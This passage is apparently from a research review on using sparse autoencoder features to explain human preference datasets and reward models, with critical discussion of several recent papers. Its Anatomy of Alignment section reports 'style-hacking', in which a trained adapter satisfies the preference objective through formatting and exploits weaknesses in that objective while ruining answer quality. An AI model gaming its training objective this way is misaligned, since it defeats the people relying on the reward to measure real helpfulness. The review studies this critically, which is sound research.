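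4. For each feature whose description passes the test, they fit a logistic regression on the raters' choices, P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ), where z is the feature's activation and ℓ is the difference in word count. The features with the largest absolute β are the dataset's main preferences.

The method uses no ℓ1 penalty on the regression weights. It ranks features one at a time, so the list can contain redundant ones.

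The first three steps never use the raters' choices. Movva and colleagues call the resulting features "measurable preferences" and use "expressed preferences" for those that also predict the choices. If no pair in a dataset contrasts a secular answer with a traditional one, the choices contain no information about which kind the raters prefer.

Two of the datasets show how much the measured preferences depend on the responses raters are given. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses come from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage with a topic. Community Alignment's responses come from a single model prompted to write four answers with diverse values, and they differ more in content, such as whether they discuss the environment. Two groups of raters with identical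 values would therefore appear to have different preferences in the two datasets.

### How much the features predict

To measure predictive power, Movva and colleagues fitted one logistic regression on all the SAE features together. They compared it with a regression on the full embedding difference and with a fine-tuned reward model. The AUCs on five of the datasets were:

| Dataset | SAE features | Full embedding | Reward model | SAE share of the reward model's gain over chance |
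|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

On average, the features achieve 84% of the embeddings' gain over chance and 67% of the reward model's. The workshop paper's phrase "much of the preference signal" refers to what the embeddings can predict, which is an easier standard than what the reward model can predict. On HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of human choices about helpfulness and harmlessness, the features fail to capture most of what the reward model predicts, and the embeddings also miss much of it.

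If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the average AUCs of 0.672 and 0.766 correspond to picking the rater's choice in about 62% and 70% of pairs, so even the reward model misses about 30%. Some of these misses come from rater carelessness and disagreement, and some may reflect preferences that the model failed to learn, but the AUC alone can't distinguish the two.

### What the concepts are

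The table gives some of the concepts, with the change in predicted win rate when a response has the feature and its length stays the same:

| Dataset | Concept | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
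| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |

Direct answers and structured formatting are preferred across the datasets, but most of the other preferences are specific to one dataset, and some reverse between datasets. Flippant jokes raise the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lower it on HH-RLHF. An informal tone helps on LMArena, but on PRISM it has the largest negative effect of the features compared. The Reddit labels come from upvotes on comments rather than pairwise judgements, so they record what a forum's readers rewarded in public.

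The sustainability result accurately describes the data, but it would be misleading as a finding about people. Three quarters of Community Alignment's raters describe themselves as politically centre or left, so hostility to environmental concerns is an unlikely explanation. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts, so raters seem to have been rejecting digressions. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to penalise discussion of sustainability when a prompt asks about it.

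A reward model can learn a bias from its preference data. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on LMArena, where people often chose a harmful answer over a refusal, and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It was right on 8.9% of the safety questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the rest of the benchmark. The pairs selected by the feature evidently affected what the model learned, even if the feature's description is not worded exactly right.

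### How well the descriptions fit

The third step tests each description by its fidelity. A language model judges which of two responses has more of the described property, answering +1, −1 or 0, and fidelity is the correlation between these answers and the feature's activation. Movva and colleagues keep a feature if the correlation is statistically significant after correcting for the number of features. With 300 pairs and 32 features, any correlation above about 0.18 passes, so a feature can be kept even if its description is poor and explains only 3% of the feature's variation.

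The descriptions had an average fidelity of 0.33. A judge who always named the right response would score about 0.8 if the activations were normally distributed, so most descriptions leave out a good deal. Movva and colleagues also chose the best of five candidate descriptions by the same fidelity score, which slightly inflates it. They call the descriptions incomplete and recommend reading pairs across the range of activations.

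SAE features still did better than the alternatives: an average of 19.6 of the 32 passed, compared with 12.7 of the 32 embedding coordinates that varied most and 4.9 of the first 32 principal components. This is one of the few direct comparisons between SAE features and raw coordinates as units for people to read. It also suggests that the test is easy to pass, since about 40% of the raw coordinates passed.

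Another check used explanations that Community Alignment's raters had written for their choices. In 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The 27-point difference is good evidence that the features are related to the raters' stated reasons. But since a third of the explanations matched inactive features, many of the concepts must be broad enough to fit almost anything.

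Three machine-learning researchers from outside the project also rated 47 of the most predictive concepts. They judged all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer. To judge interpretability, they were asked whether the concept was clear and easy to recognise in a response, so their ratings don't show whether the description matches the feature.

The main alternative method, Inverse Constitutional AI, prompts a language model to propose principles that explain individual choices and then clusters those principles. In a regression with ten concepts from each method on each of five datasets, 34 of the 50 SAE concepts were significant, compared with 21 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI missed the preference for unsafe answers on LMArena and tended to find general concepts, such as creativity and clarity.

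### A reward model with an SAE inside

A description of a dataset can stop at the data. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, instead build the features into a reward model, which they call SARM:

1. They train an SAE on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, using only the last token of each sentence, because they want features of whole sentences and not of single words.
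2. They remove all the layers above the middle one and put the SAE's encoder and a linear head in their place.
3. They freeze the encoder and train the lower layers and the head on 80,000 preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

The reward is the sum of each feature's activation times its weight. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the dictionary has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active on a response. One can therefore explain a single reward in at most 192 terms. But nothing in the training pushes the head's weights to zero, so one can't summarise the whole head as briefly.

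The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 72.3 and Skywork-Llama-8B at 71.8. Replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer lowered the score to 68.4, so the pretraining helps. SARM was not compared with an ordinary dense head on the same half of the network with the same training, so the results show that a reward model with readable parts can be competitive, but not how much those parts raise or lower the score. In tests on the smaller Llama, increasing the number of active features from 48 to 240 raised the score only from 62.0 to 62.9. Using 48 features therefore lowers the score only slightly and makes the reward much easier to check.

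There is less evidence that the individual features can be interpreted. Zhang and colleagues list ten features, with GPT-4o's explanations and a few example texts for each. Feature 17289, "harmful actions and advice", has a weight of −0.00088, and its examples are about stealing credit cards, destroying evidence and suicide. Feature 60427, "ethical considerations", has a weight of +0.00071, but one of its three examples is a closing offer to answer any other questions, which has little to do with ethics. The same sentence about reusable code appears as an example for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice".

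These are illustrations chosen from tens of thousands of features. No test on new texts measures how often the explanations are right, and it is unclear how much of a typical reward the ten features account for. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unsupervised training does not guarantee that features will match human concepts.

They also tested whether changing a weight has a selective effect. They picked the feature most associated with safe responses on one dataset, multiplied its weight by a constant, and looked at rewards on RewardBench 2. Rewards for the chosen answers to safety questions rose, while the distribution for all other responses barely changed. Because the head is linear, this in effect tests where the feature is active. The result supports the safety label on new data, but only for one feature. The comparison group also mixes rejected safety answers with every response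 to the other questions, so a shift among the rejected safety answers could be hard to see.

### Selected directions without sparse inputs

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the language model frozen, which makes it closer to a probe. It runs the chosen and rejected responses through an existing SAE and records how often each feature is active at the last token. A feature's score is the difference between the two rates, so one active on 30% of chosen responses and 10% of rejected ones scores 0.2. The method uses the 128 features with the highest scores and the 128 with the lowest.

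Liu and colleagues then discard the SAE's activations and instead give the head the inner product of the hidden state with each of the 256 dictionary directions. The descriptions of the SAE features were written for the activations, so they don't apply to these projections. A feature described as "untrue remarks" is zero on most texts, but the projection onto its direction is almost never zero, because it also includes contributions from every other feature that overlaps with that direction.

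The head itself is a neural network with a hidden layer of 512 units, so it has about 132,000 weights. That is under 1% of what the competing reward models train, but a plain linear head on the same hidden state of Gemma-2-9B would need only 3,584. These are the accuracies with different inputs to the head:

| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of SAE features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
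| Projections onto random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Projections onto selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Whole hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Selected directions score 1.4 to 2.9 points higher in accuracy than random ones and nearly match the whole hidden state. With around 1,000 test pairs per dataset, each accuracy has a standard error of a bit under one point, so the smallest gain could be partly luck. The SAE activations, the inputs that people can read, do only about as well as random projections (top of the table).

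SparseRM was more accurate on TruthfulQA than all the reward models it was compared with that fine-tune the language model, and it beat most of them on the two safety datasets. It used only about 1,000 training pairs for each dataset. Liu and colleagues also used it to filter training data for a chat model, where it did 0.3 to 1.2 points better than the head on the whole hidden state. They attribute this to more robust features, but differences this small could be noise, and repeated runs would be needed to check.

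For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they looked up public descriptions of the ten highest-ranked features. By their count, four of the ten concern the correctness of a statement:

| Feature | Description |
|---|---|
| 86761 | Concluding or summarising statements |
| 13277 | Negation or disagreement |
| 11930 | Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling |
| 4128 | Wrong, untrue remarks |

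Only the last description is plainly about correctness. Negation might work for a simpler reason, since a true answer to a question based on a myth often has to deny something. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model has internal mechanisms for judging answers, but four short descriptions can't establish that. The labels also come from the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers, not from raters' choices. Selecting a feature about truth is therefore a hoped-for result, but it doesn't show whether people reward truth when they compare responses.

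### Style and substance

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) approach the same question in *The Anatomy of Alignment* by training a chat model. They freeze a Gemma-2 model and its SAE, and train a small adapter that raises or lowers SAE features in one layer at each token. An ℓ1 penalty keeps the number of adjusted features low, averaging 95 for the 2-billion-parameter model and 58 for the 9-billion one. They train the adapter to make the chosen responses more probable than the rejected ones, as measured by each response's log probability divided by its length.

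A language model sorted the features by their descriptions. Alignment features concern ethics, safety and honesty, while style features concern formatting, lists and punctuation. Ferrao and colleagues then switched off the adapter's changes to each group and measured the training loss:

| Condition | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
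| Changes to alignment features off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Changes to style features off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both off | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| New adapter trained without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

In the smaller model, style features account for 58% of the improvement and alignment features for 1%. Ferrao and colleagues call this style-hacking, meaning that the adapter satisfies the objective through presentation instead of content. The result fits Movva and colleagues' finding that formatting strongly affects human choices.

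In the larger model, switching off style features removes only 21% of the improvement, and more than half remains with both groups off, so much of the improvement depends on features in neither group. When Ferrao and colleagues trained a new adapter that couldn't change style features, it achieved 96% of the original improvement (last row of the table). Training used other features when style features weren't available, much as a sparse head can replace one coordinate with a near-copy. The importance of style features in a trained model therefore doesn't show that the preferences can only be satisfied through style.

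The adapters also damaged the models. The larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 75.7% to zero. Training without style features raised the win rate only to 5.6%. Because the adapters lowered the loss while ruining the answers, they probably exploited weaknesses in the objective, so the features they used may be poor evidence of what made the chosen responses better. The sorting of features is also approximate, since the language model's labels agreed only moderately with human labels.

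The experiment is also limited as evidence about people because its preference dataset, UltraFeedback, consists of ratings by AI models. If style is a shortcut to high ratings in this dataset, that reflects a bias in how language models rate responses.

### Do people care about only a few things?

Even in ideal data, a sparse head can predict choices well from a few concepts while missing many others that have small weights, so its success doesn't show that people care about only a few things. If people care about 200 independent, equally variable properties with weights proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the top ten account for 94.5% of the variance in reward differences, although the other 190 matter to everyone.

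The number of concepts also depends on how finely one divides them. Movva and colleagues use 32 features because larger dictionaries contain more redundancy and don't improve prediction. But on Community Alignment, raising the number from 32 to 128 increased the number of distinct features from 24 to 72. One concept in the smaller dictionary combines at least two preferences: giving direct, practical suggestions and not reframing the question in ethical, philosophical or systemic terms.

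A concept that predicts preferences may also be a proxy for something nobody measured. Length is the best-known case, and without the control for word count, features that resemble length appear among the main preferences. Controlling for length doesn't always remove the problem. Suppose raters care only about thoroughness, which has a correlation of 0.6 with both length and the use of headings, which have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. A linear regression of thoroughness on headings alone gives headings a weight of 0.6. Adding length reduces this to 0.4, even though raters give headings no weight. Controlling for length can also remove a real preference if raters partly want the extra information in a longer answer.

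Averaging over raters also hides preferences. If 60% of raters choose the shorter answer 80% of the time and the other 40% choose the longer one 80% of the time, shorter answers win 56% of comparisons overall. This looks like a mild preference for short answers, which no rater has. If the raters are split evenly, the average preference disappears and the method selects nothing, even though every rater has a strong preference. Real raters do differ like this. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's raters prefer paragraphs to lists, although raters on average strongly prefer lists.

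The choice of prompts also affects which features are selected. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. This is sensible for studying subjective preferences, but it means that correctness, which many people would rank first, has little chance of being selected. Embedding the response without its prompt also makes relevance and correctness harder to detect, because both depend on the question. On HH-RLHF, adding interactions between prompt and response raised the embedding's AUC from 0.647 to 0.674.

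Finally, noise can hide weak or rare preferences. Suppose that in 1% of 10,000 pairs, only one response warns of a dangerous drug interaction, and raters choose that response 60% of the time. The expected 60 wins out of 100 are two standard errors above an even split. After correcting for tests of 32 features, significance requires about 3.2 standard errors, so a study would detect this preference roughly one time in eight. Careless labels make preferences even harder to detect. If raters answer 30% of pairs at random, a true preference of 70% appears as 64%, and detecting it takes about twice as many pairs.

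Collecting more choices of the same kind would reduce the sampling noise but not the other problems. To find out whether people care about something rare, one has to write pairs that differ in it and ask people which they prefer.

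## Whether selected features are what a reward model uses

A reward model's hidden state can contain information that has no effect on the reward. Suppose the final hidden state has two coordinates, the first tracking politeness and the second accuracy, and the reward head has the weights (1, 0). A probe on the second coordinate would detect accurate responses perfectly, yet changing that coordinate would not change the reward. If raters value accuracy, a new sparse head trained on their choices would select the second coordinate, which helps predict those choices but has zero weight in the original reward head.

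The fifth claim was that the selected units are both what raters value and what the reward model uses. A strong association with the output doesn't show that the model uses a unit, so testing this requires changing the unit inside the model and measuring the effect on the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives an example from a language model whose answer was "Turkish". Setting the top-ranked SAE feature to zero barely changed the probability of that answer, while setting the 23rd-ranked feature to zero, an edit one quarter as large, raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

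The direction of an edit explains the difference. If g is the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden state, a small edit Δ changes the output by about g·Δ. An edit of length 1 therefore has the largest effect when it points along g, and even an edit of length 4 has almost no effect if it is at right angles to g. Computing g takes a single backward pass, and g·Δ closely predicted both results in this example.

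An intervention can also make a used feature look unused. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matches SAE directions to the known features of toy models by the absolute value of their cosine, so a direction and its opposite count as equally good matches. In one check, the matched direction pointed the wrong way, so turning the feature "on" pushed the output below zero. The model's ReLU set the negative output to zero, and the measured effect was exactly zero.

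### Frozen and fully trained backbones

Preference training usually changes every layer of a reward model, so its hidden states differ from those of the frozen language model that a sparse head reads. The same coordinate, say 517, may therefore encode largely unrelated information in the two models.

The gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the chosen response's hidden state is −(1 − p)w, where p is the probability the model gives to the rater's choice. Each step of preference training therefore pushes the chosen response's hidden state along w and the rejected one's against it. This happens even if w is random, as it is at the start of training.

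The reward head's weights may hardly change during training. Suppose they start with a typical size of 0.02, and training takes 4,800 steps with Adam at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. A weight can move by about 0.05 if every step has the same sign, but by only about 0.0007 if the signs are random. Near the lower figure, the reward direction stays almost where it began and the backbone adapts to it. The head's individual weights would then be mostly noise from initialization, even in an excellent reward model.

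A frozen head could still be a useful guide to what a reward model uses if preference training mostly rescales features the language model already had. This is plausible because preference training is short compared with pretraining, but it needs evidence for each model.

### Better predictions from features the reward ignores

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) trained new linear heads on the frozen hidden states of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. This model was already fully trained as a reward model, so its original head can serve as a reference for what the reward depends on. Their data came from PRISM and Community Alignment, which record who made each choice.

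They give user u the reward

r_u = h·V(w̄ + δ_u).

Each of the K columns of V is a direction in the 4,096-dimensional hidden state. The weights w̄ are the same for everyone, and δ_u is user u's deviation from them. If one column tracked formality and had a shared weight of 0.5, a user with a deviation of −0.8 would have a weight of −0.3 and prefer informal answers.

The columns of V have no fixed meaning, because replacing V with VR and every weight vector w with R⁻¹w leaves all the rewards unchanged for any invertible matrix R. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret the product Vw̄, which they call the population direction. They fit it with ℓ2 penalties, so it is dense. They select features only after the fit, by listing the 50 SAE features that the direction projects onto most strongly.

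On Community Alignment, Skywork's own head predicted 64.0% of held-out choices correctly, and the new heads did 3.0 points better on average over five seeds. A separate fit on a single split gives the directions in more detail:

| Direction | Cosine with Skywork's head, Community Alignment | Accuracy | Cosine with Skywork's head, PRISM | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork's head | 1 | 63.6% | 1 | 59.0% |
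| Average of chosen minus rejected | 0.451 | 63.8% | 0.428 | 59.1% |
| Population direction | 0.055 | 70.5% | 0.012 | 63.3% |
| Population direction without its component along the head | 0 | 66.3% | 0 | 62.9% |

(It is unclear why the gain on Community Alignment is 6.9 points here and 3.0 in the five-seed runs, so its exact size is uncertain.)

The last row shows that information can be readable from the final hidden state without being used by Skywork's head. The direction in that row is orthogonal to the head, so moving the hidden state along it doesn't change the Skywork reward, yet it predicts people's choices better than the reward does. On Community Alignment, its scores have a correlation of only 0.078 with Skywork's, so most of the information in its scores is not in the reward. The two overlap much more on PRISM, where the correlation is 0.553.

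The population direction and Skywork's head share two of their top 50 SAE features on Community Alignment and one on PRISM. Two random lists of 50 from a dictionary of 16,384 features would share fewer, 0.15 on average, but the population direction's list would still be almost entirely wrong as an explanation of Skywork's rewards.

The two heads nevertheless rank responses similarly, with score correlations of 0.749 on Community Alignment and 0.630 on PRISM. The reported figures imply that on Community Alignment, scores vary roughly 20 times as much along Skywork's head as along the rest of the population direction, so a component of only 0.055 along the head affects the ranking about as much as the rest does. Preference training would produce this pattern because it spreads responses out along the reward direction.

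Removing that component reduces the population direction's squared length by only 0.3%, but it reduces the direction's 6.9-point advantage on Community Alignment by 4.2 points. Eldagla and colleagues write that the removal changes neither the feature list nor the accuracy. Their figures support this for PRISM but not for Community Alignment, where 43 of the 50 features remain and accuracy clearly falls.

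### Accuracy does not fix the direction

When inputs are correlated, a sparse head can predict equally well from different sets of features, and a dense head can predict equally well from different directions. Eldagla and colleagues randomly split 941 Community Alignment users into two groups and fitted a head to each. The two heads' directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but their scores had a correlation of 0.92. On the second group's held-out pairs, the first group's head was 67.0% accurate and the second group's own head was 67.2% accurate.

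This can happen because responses differ very little along many directions of the hidden state. If the typical difference along one of them is 0.01, changing the head's weight on it by 1 changes a typical reward difference by only 0.01. The data barely constrain that weight, so noise can determine it. Repeating the fit on the same data with ten random seeds gave an average cosine of 0.9999, so a check that varied only the seed would have missed the problem.

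A low cosine between two heads is therefore weak evidence that they respond to different things, and a small overlap between their feature lists is probably weak evidence too. The natural comparison for an overlap of two features out of 50 is the overlap between lists from two random halves of the same users, which Eldagla and colleagues do not give. Their evidence that the population direction differs from Skywork's head is stronger, because the population direction also predicts better.

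### Shared and personal preferences

The method was mainly meant to find out how individuals differ, but the result was negative. Setting every δ_u to zero, which leaves one head for everyone, changed accuracy on Community Alignment by less than a tenth of a point. Looking only at the 37 users with at least 250 pairs showed no benefit from the personal terms, and neither did removing the penalty on those terms. For 60 new users, a personal term gave 65.4% accuracy after five pairs and 66.1% after 50, while the population direction alone gave 66.6%.

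The method might simply be unable to find personal preferences, so Eldagla and colleagues planted some:

- They created 60 artificial users who liked and disliked different concepts. On one split, a single head for everyone was 52% accurate, while each user's own direction was 91% accurate.
- They altered real PRISM hidden states so that two groups of users had opposite preferences along one chosen direction. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

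Both signals were strong. In the PRISM test, the weaker of the two planted signals that raised accuracy was half as long as a typical difference vector. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector's component along a random direction is normally about 1/64 of the vector's length, so the planted signal was about 32 times larger. The artificial users made no careless choices, and the data excluded pairs they were nearly indifferent between. Even then, the method matched only about half of the users to their own direction.

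Eldagla and colleagues therefore do not claim that individual preferences are absent. Movva and colleagues found that Community Alignment's raters disagreed over lists, which suggests that such preferences exist. Skywork's training may also have discarded some of the relevant information, because the backbone was trained to predict one score for everybody.

In *Capturing Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) argue for personal rewards. They model each person's reward as a linear combination of general reward features, which they learn from many raters and then reweight for a new person. Their error bound depends on the number of raters as well as the number of comparisons, which makes sense because even many choices by one person cannot show how other people differ. In their experiments, the benefit grew with the number of raters and with how much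 the raters disagreed.

The two results are compatible. The artificial users disagreed strongly, and personal terms helped them a lot. Barreto and colleagues also learn features to tell people apart, while Eldagla and colleagues can use only what a linear head extracts from an existing reward model.

### Named directions depend on who wrote the examples

A reward direction can also be compared with directions for named concepts instead of SAE features. Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write pairs of responses that differ in one concept, such as confidence, and used the average difference between their hidden states as the concept's direction. The population direction had a significant cosine with seven of eleven concepts, but the cosines were small. The largest was 0.077, for confidence, compared with about 0.016 for a typical random direction.

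They then had a different language model write texts for six of the concepts, using the same prompts. The directions from the two models' texts had an average cosine of 0.667. The cosine was 0.953 for creativity but −0.248 for repetition, so the two repetition directions were partly opposed. A shortage of examples cannot explain these differences, because directions from two halves of one model's texts had cosines of 0.85 to 0.99.

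The texts from both writers looked correct on inspection, but each writer presumably varied other things along with the concept. A response that repeats itself might also be longer, simpler or more emphatic, depending on who writes it. The name of a direction therefore describes a set of examples, and it needs the same tests as the name of an SAE feature. Eldagla and colleagues recommend averaging over several writers or at least reporting which one produced the texts.

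### Tracing the reward through the layers

A reward model's linear head makes it possible to divide a reward among the layers exactly, apart from the final normalisation. The final hidden state is the sum of the token embedding and everything that the attention and MLP layers add to it, so

r = w·h_embed + Σ(w·attn_ℓ + w·mlp_ℓ) + b.

Each term is that component's attribution. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a single-author preprint, presents a software library built on this decomposition and compares attribution with patching. Patching a component means replacing its activations on the chosen response with those from the rejected response, running the rest of the model, and recording how much the reward changes.

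A layer's attribution can differ from the effect of deleting it because later layers can use its output. Suppose an early layer writes the value 2 to a coordinate that has a weight of 0 in the reward head. A later layer multiplies this value by 3 and writes the result to a coordinate that has a weight of 1. The later layer's attribution is 6 and the early layer's is 0, but deleting either layer lowers the reward by 6.

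Nadaf ranked the 64 attention and MLP components of two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, by the size of each measure. The rank correlations, where 1 would mean the same order, were:

| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

Each correlation here comes from one preference pair, and each model's mean covers only three pairs. The roughly 695 pairs per model mentioned in the abstract were used in other experiments. Three pairs per model are enough to show that attribution can predict the effect of patching poorly, but too few to show how often it does.

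On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last MLP had the largest attribution, at 5.60, and the first MLP had the largest patching effect, at 30.31. Nadaf explains the small patching effects of late MLPs by redundancy, in which other parts of the model compensate for the change. Redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP, because only the final normalisation comes after it. If 5.60 is the difference between its contributions to the two responses' rewards, swapping its output should change the reward by roughly the same amount. Perhaps 5.60 is instead its contribution to one response's reward, or the swap does not line up the final tokens of responses with different lengths. This discrepancy should be resolved before anyone relies on the correlations.

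The results also concern whole layer components, each of which contains thousands of features. The corresponding formula for SAE features is

r ≈ Σ f_i(w·d_i) + constant,

where f_i is a feature's activation and d_i its direction. For an SAE on the final hidden state, attribution and effect nearly coincide. If w·d_i is 0.3 and the feature's activation is 2, removing it lowers the reward by 0.6, apart from any effect of normalisation. For an SAE on a middle layer, the later layers can amplify, cancel or ignore the feature, so one has to intervene. Nadaf proposes testing whether a small number of features account for most of the reward, which is close to the central question about sparse heads, but has not run the experiment.

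Nadaf added concept directions to Skywork's hidden state and measured the reward. The reward rose in a straight line, which Nadaf takes as a strong sign that the model represents the concepts linearly. But for all six concepts, the slope is between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine between the concept and the reward direction. Adding any vector just before a linear head would give this result, whatever the vector represents. The cosines are also positive for both confidence and hedging, which are near-opposites, so the directions probably share a component that isn't specific to the concepts they are named after.

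### Removing features from a reward model

The information a probe can read from a model can differ greatly from the information the model uses. The first version of *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023) gives an early example, though it examines chat models after preference training, not reward models. Its probes on SAE outputs separated positive from negative feedback with at least 99.8% accuracy on two tasks. On a third task, where the reward depended on the sentiment of each word, the probes' predictions correlated only weakly with the true word scores (0.02 to 0.09).

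The researchers set to zero the SAE features that GPT-4 judged relevant to the sentiment task. Average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. Features with relevant descriptions therefore don't necessarily have a large effect on reward. These figures don't show that readable features went unused, because the near-perfect probes were for other tasks.

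In 2024, researchers trained SAEs on six layers of a preference model, used gradients to estimate every feature's effect on the reward, and removed the top 300 features one at a time. One feature responded to "know" in the phrase "I don't know". Removing it raised the reward of a response containing that phrase from 4.79 to 6.02 and had no effect on the competing response, where the feature was inactive.

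The researchers also edited the text, which tests a feature's description as well as the feature itself. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its reward, and removing the matching features took away part of the increase. Adding web addresses lowered the reward, and removing the five most relevant features did not bring it back to its original level. Some features for films and famous people appeared to affect the reward, but the researchers could not raise it by editing the text to match those features.

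The researchers did not report what share of the reward differences the features explained, saying only that it was less than 100%. They also searched only the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward differences, out of roughly 160,000, so they could easily have missed features that matter a little on most pairs.

The penalty for web addresses clearly came from the training data. In 940 training pairs, only the rejected response contained a web address, and in 199, only the chosen one did. The model had learned a real regularity, but raters may have been rejecting invented links or poor answers that happened to contain links. The reward model therefore uses a feature that raters may not care about, the reverse of the accuracy coordinate in the opening example.

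More recent work removes features in order to repair reward models. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies models that change their preference when the wording changes but the substance does not. One of its methods adds a warning to the better answer and a sentence such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the worse one. The paper then finds the SAE features whose average activation rises most under such changes and suppresses them as follows:

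1. It replaces the hidden state in one layer with the SAE's reconstruction.
2. It multiplies the activation of each selected feature by a factor η, which is zero or negative. Zero removes the feature, and a negative value reverses its contribution.
3. It runs the remaining layers as usual, with no retraining.

The paper reports that this substantially reduces wrong preferences on tests of harmlessness and hallucination while preserving performance on ordinary inputs. If so, the suppressed features probably helped cause the errors, since the later layers and the head stayed the same. The comparison should include the SAE's reconstruction with no features suppressed, because reconstruction loses some information, and that loss could also remove the effect of a misleading phrase. The features that make a model vulnerable to added phrases may not be the ones it uses for ordinary responses.

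A second method in the same paper learns a correction from all the SAE features. Its success would be evidence only that the information can be read from the features, not that the reward model uses it, because the correction is a new predictor, much like a new head. The same applies to the paper's classifier, which is trained to detect the altered inputs from SAE features.

Other interventions test this less directly. *SAFER* (2025) finds safety-related features inside a reward model by comparing their activations on chosen and rejected responses, then uses them to decide which training pairs to corrupt or clean. A change in the retrained model shows that those pairs mattered, but not that the original model used the features. Zhang and colleagues edited the head's weight on a safety feature rather than the feature itself.

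*Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) works on reward models that score a chain of reasoning. It treats certain SAE features as confounders, meaning common causes of the reasoning and the score, and adjusts the score for them statistically. However, the model computes these features from the reasoning text, so they are effects of the text rather than causes, and each has only one value for a given text. The adjustment might still improve the scores, but that would not show that the features are confounders.

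None of these studies takes the features that a sparse head selects on a frozen language model and removes them from a reward model trained from it. That experiment would have four steps:

1. Fit a sparse head on the SAE features of the frozen model, and train a full reward model from the same starting point.
2. Check that the SAE still reconstructs the trained model's hidden states well. If it doesn't, the features have changed too much for the comparison to make sense.
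3. On new pairs, replace the trained model's hidden states with their reconstructions and record the reward differences.
4. Remove the selected features and record the differences again. Repeat this with random features that are equally active and have equally large effects on the hidden state.

Suppose removing the selected features reduces the average reward difference in favour of the chosen response from 2.0 to 0.5, while removing the random ones reduces it only to 1.8. The selected features would account for about 75% of the difference and the random ones for 10%, which would be strong evidence that the reward model uses what the frozen head selected. A small fall after removing the selected features would be harder to interpret, because the model could have near-copies of them elsewhere. Removing whole groups of correlated features would help to show whether the model relies on such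 copies or doesn't use the features at all.
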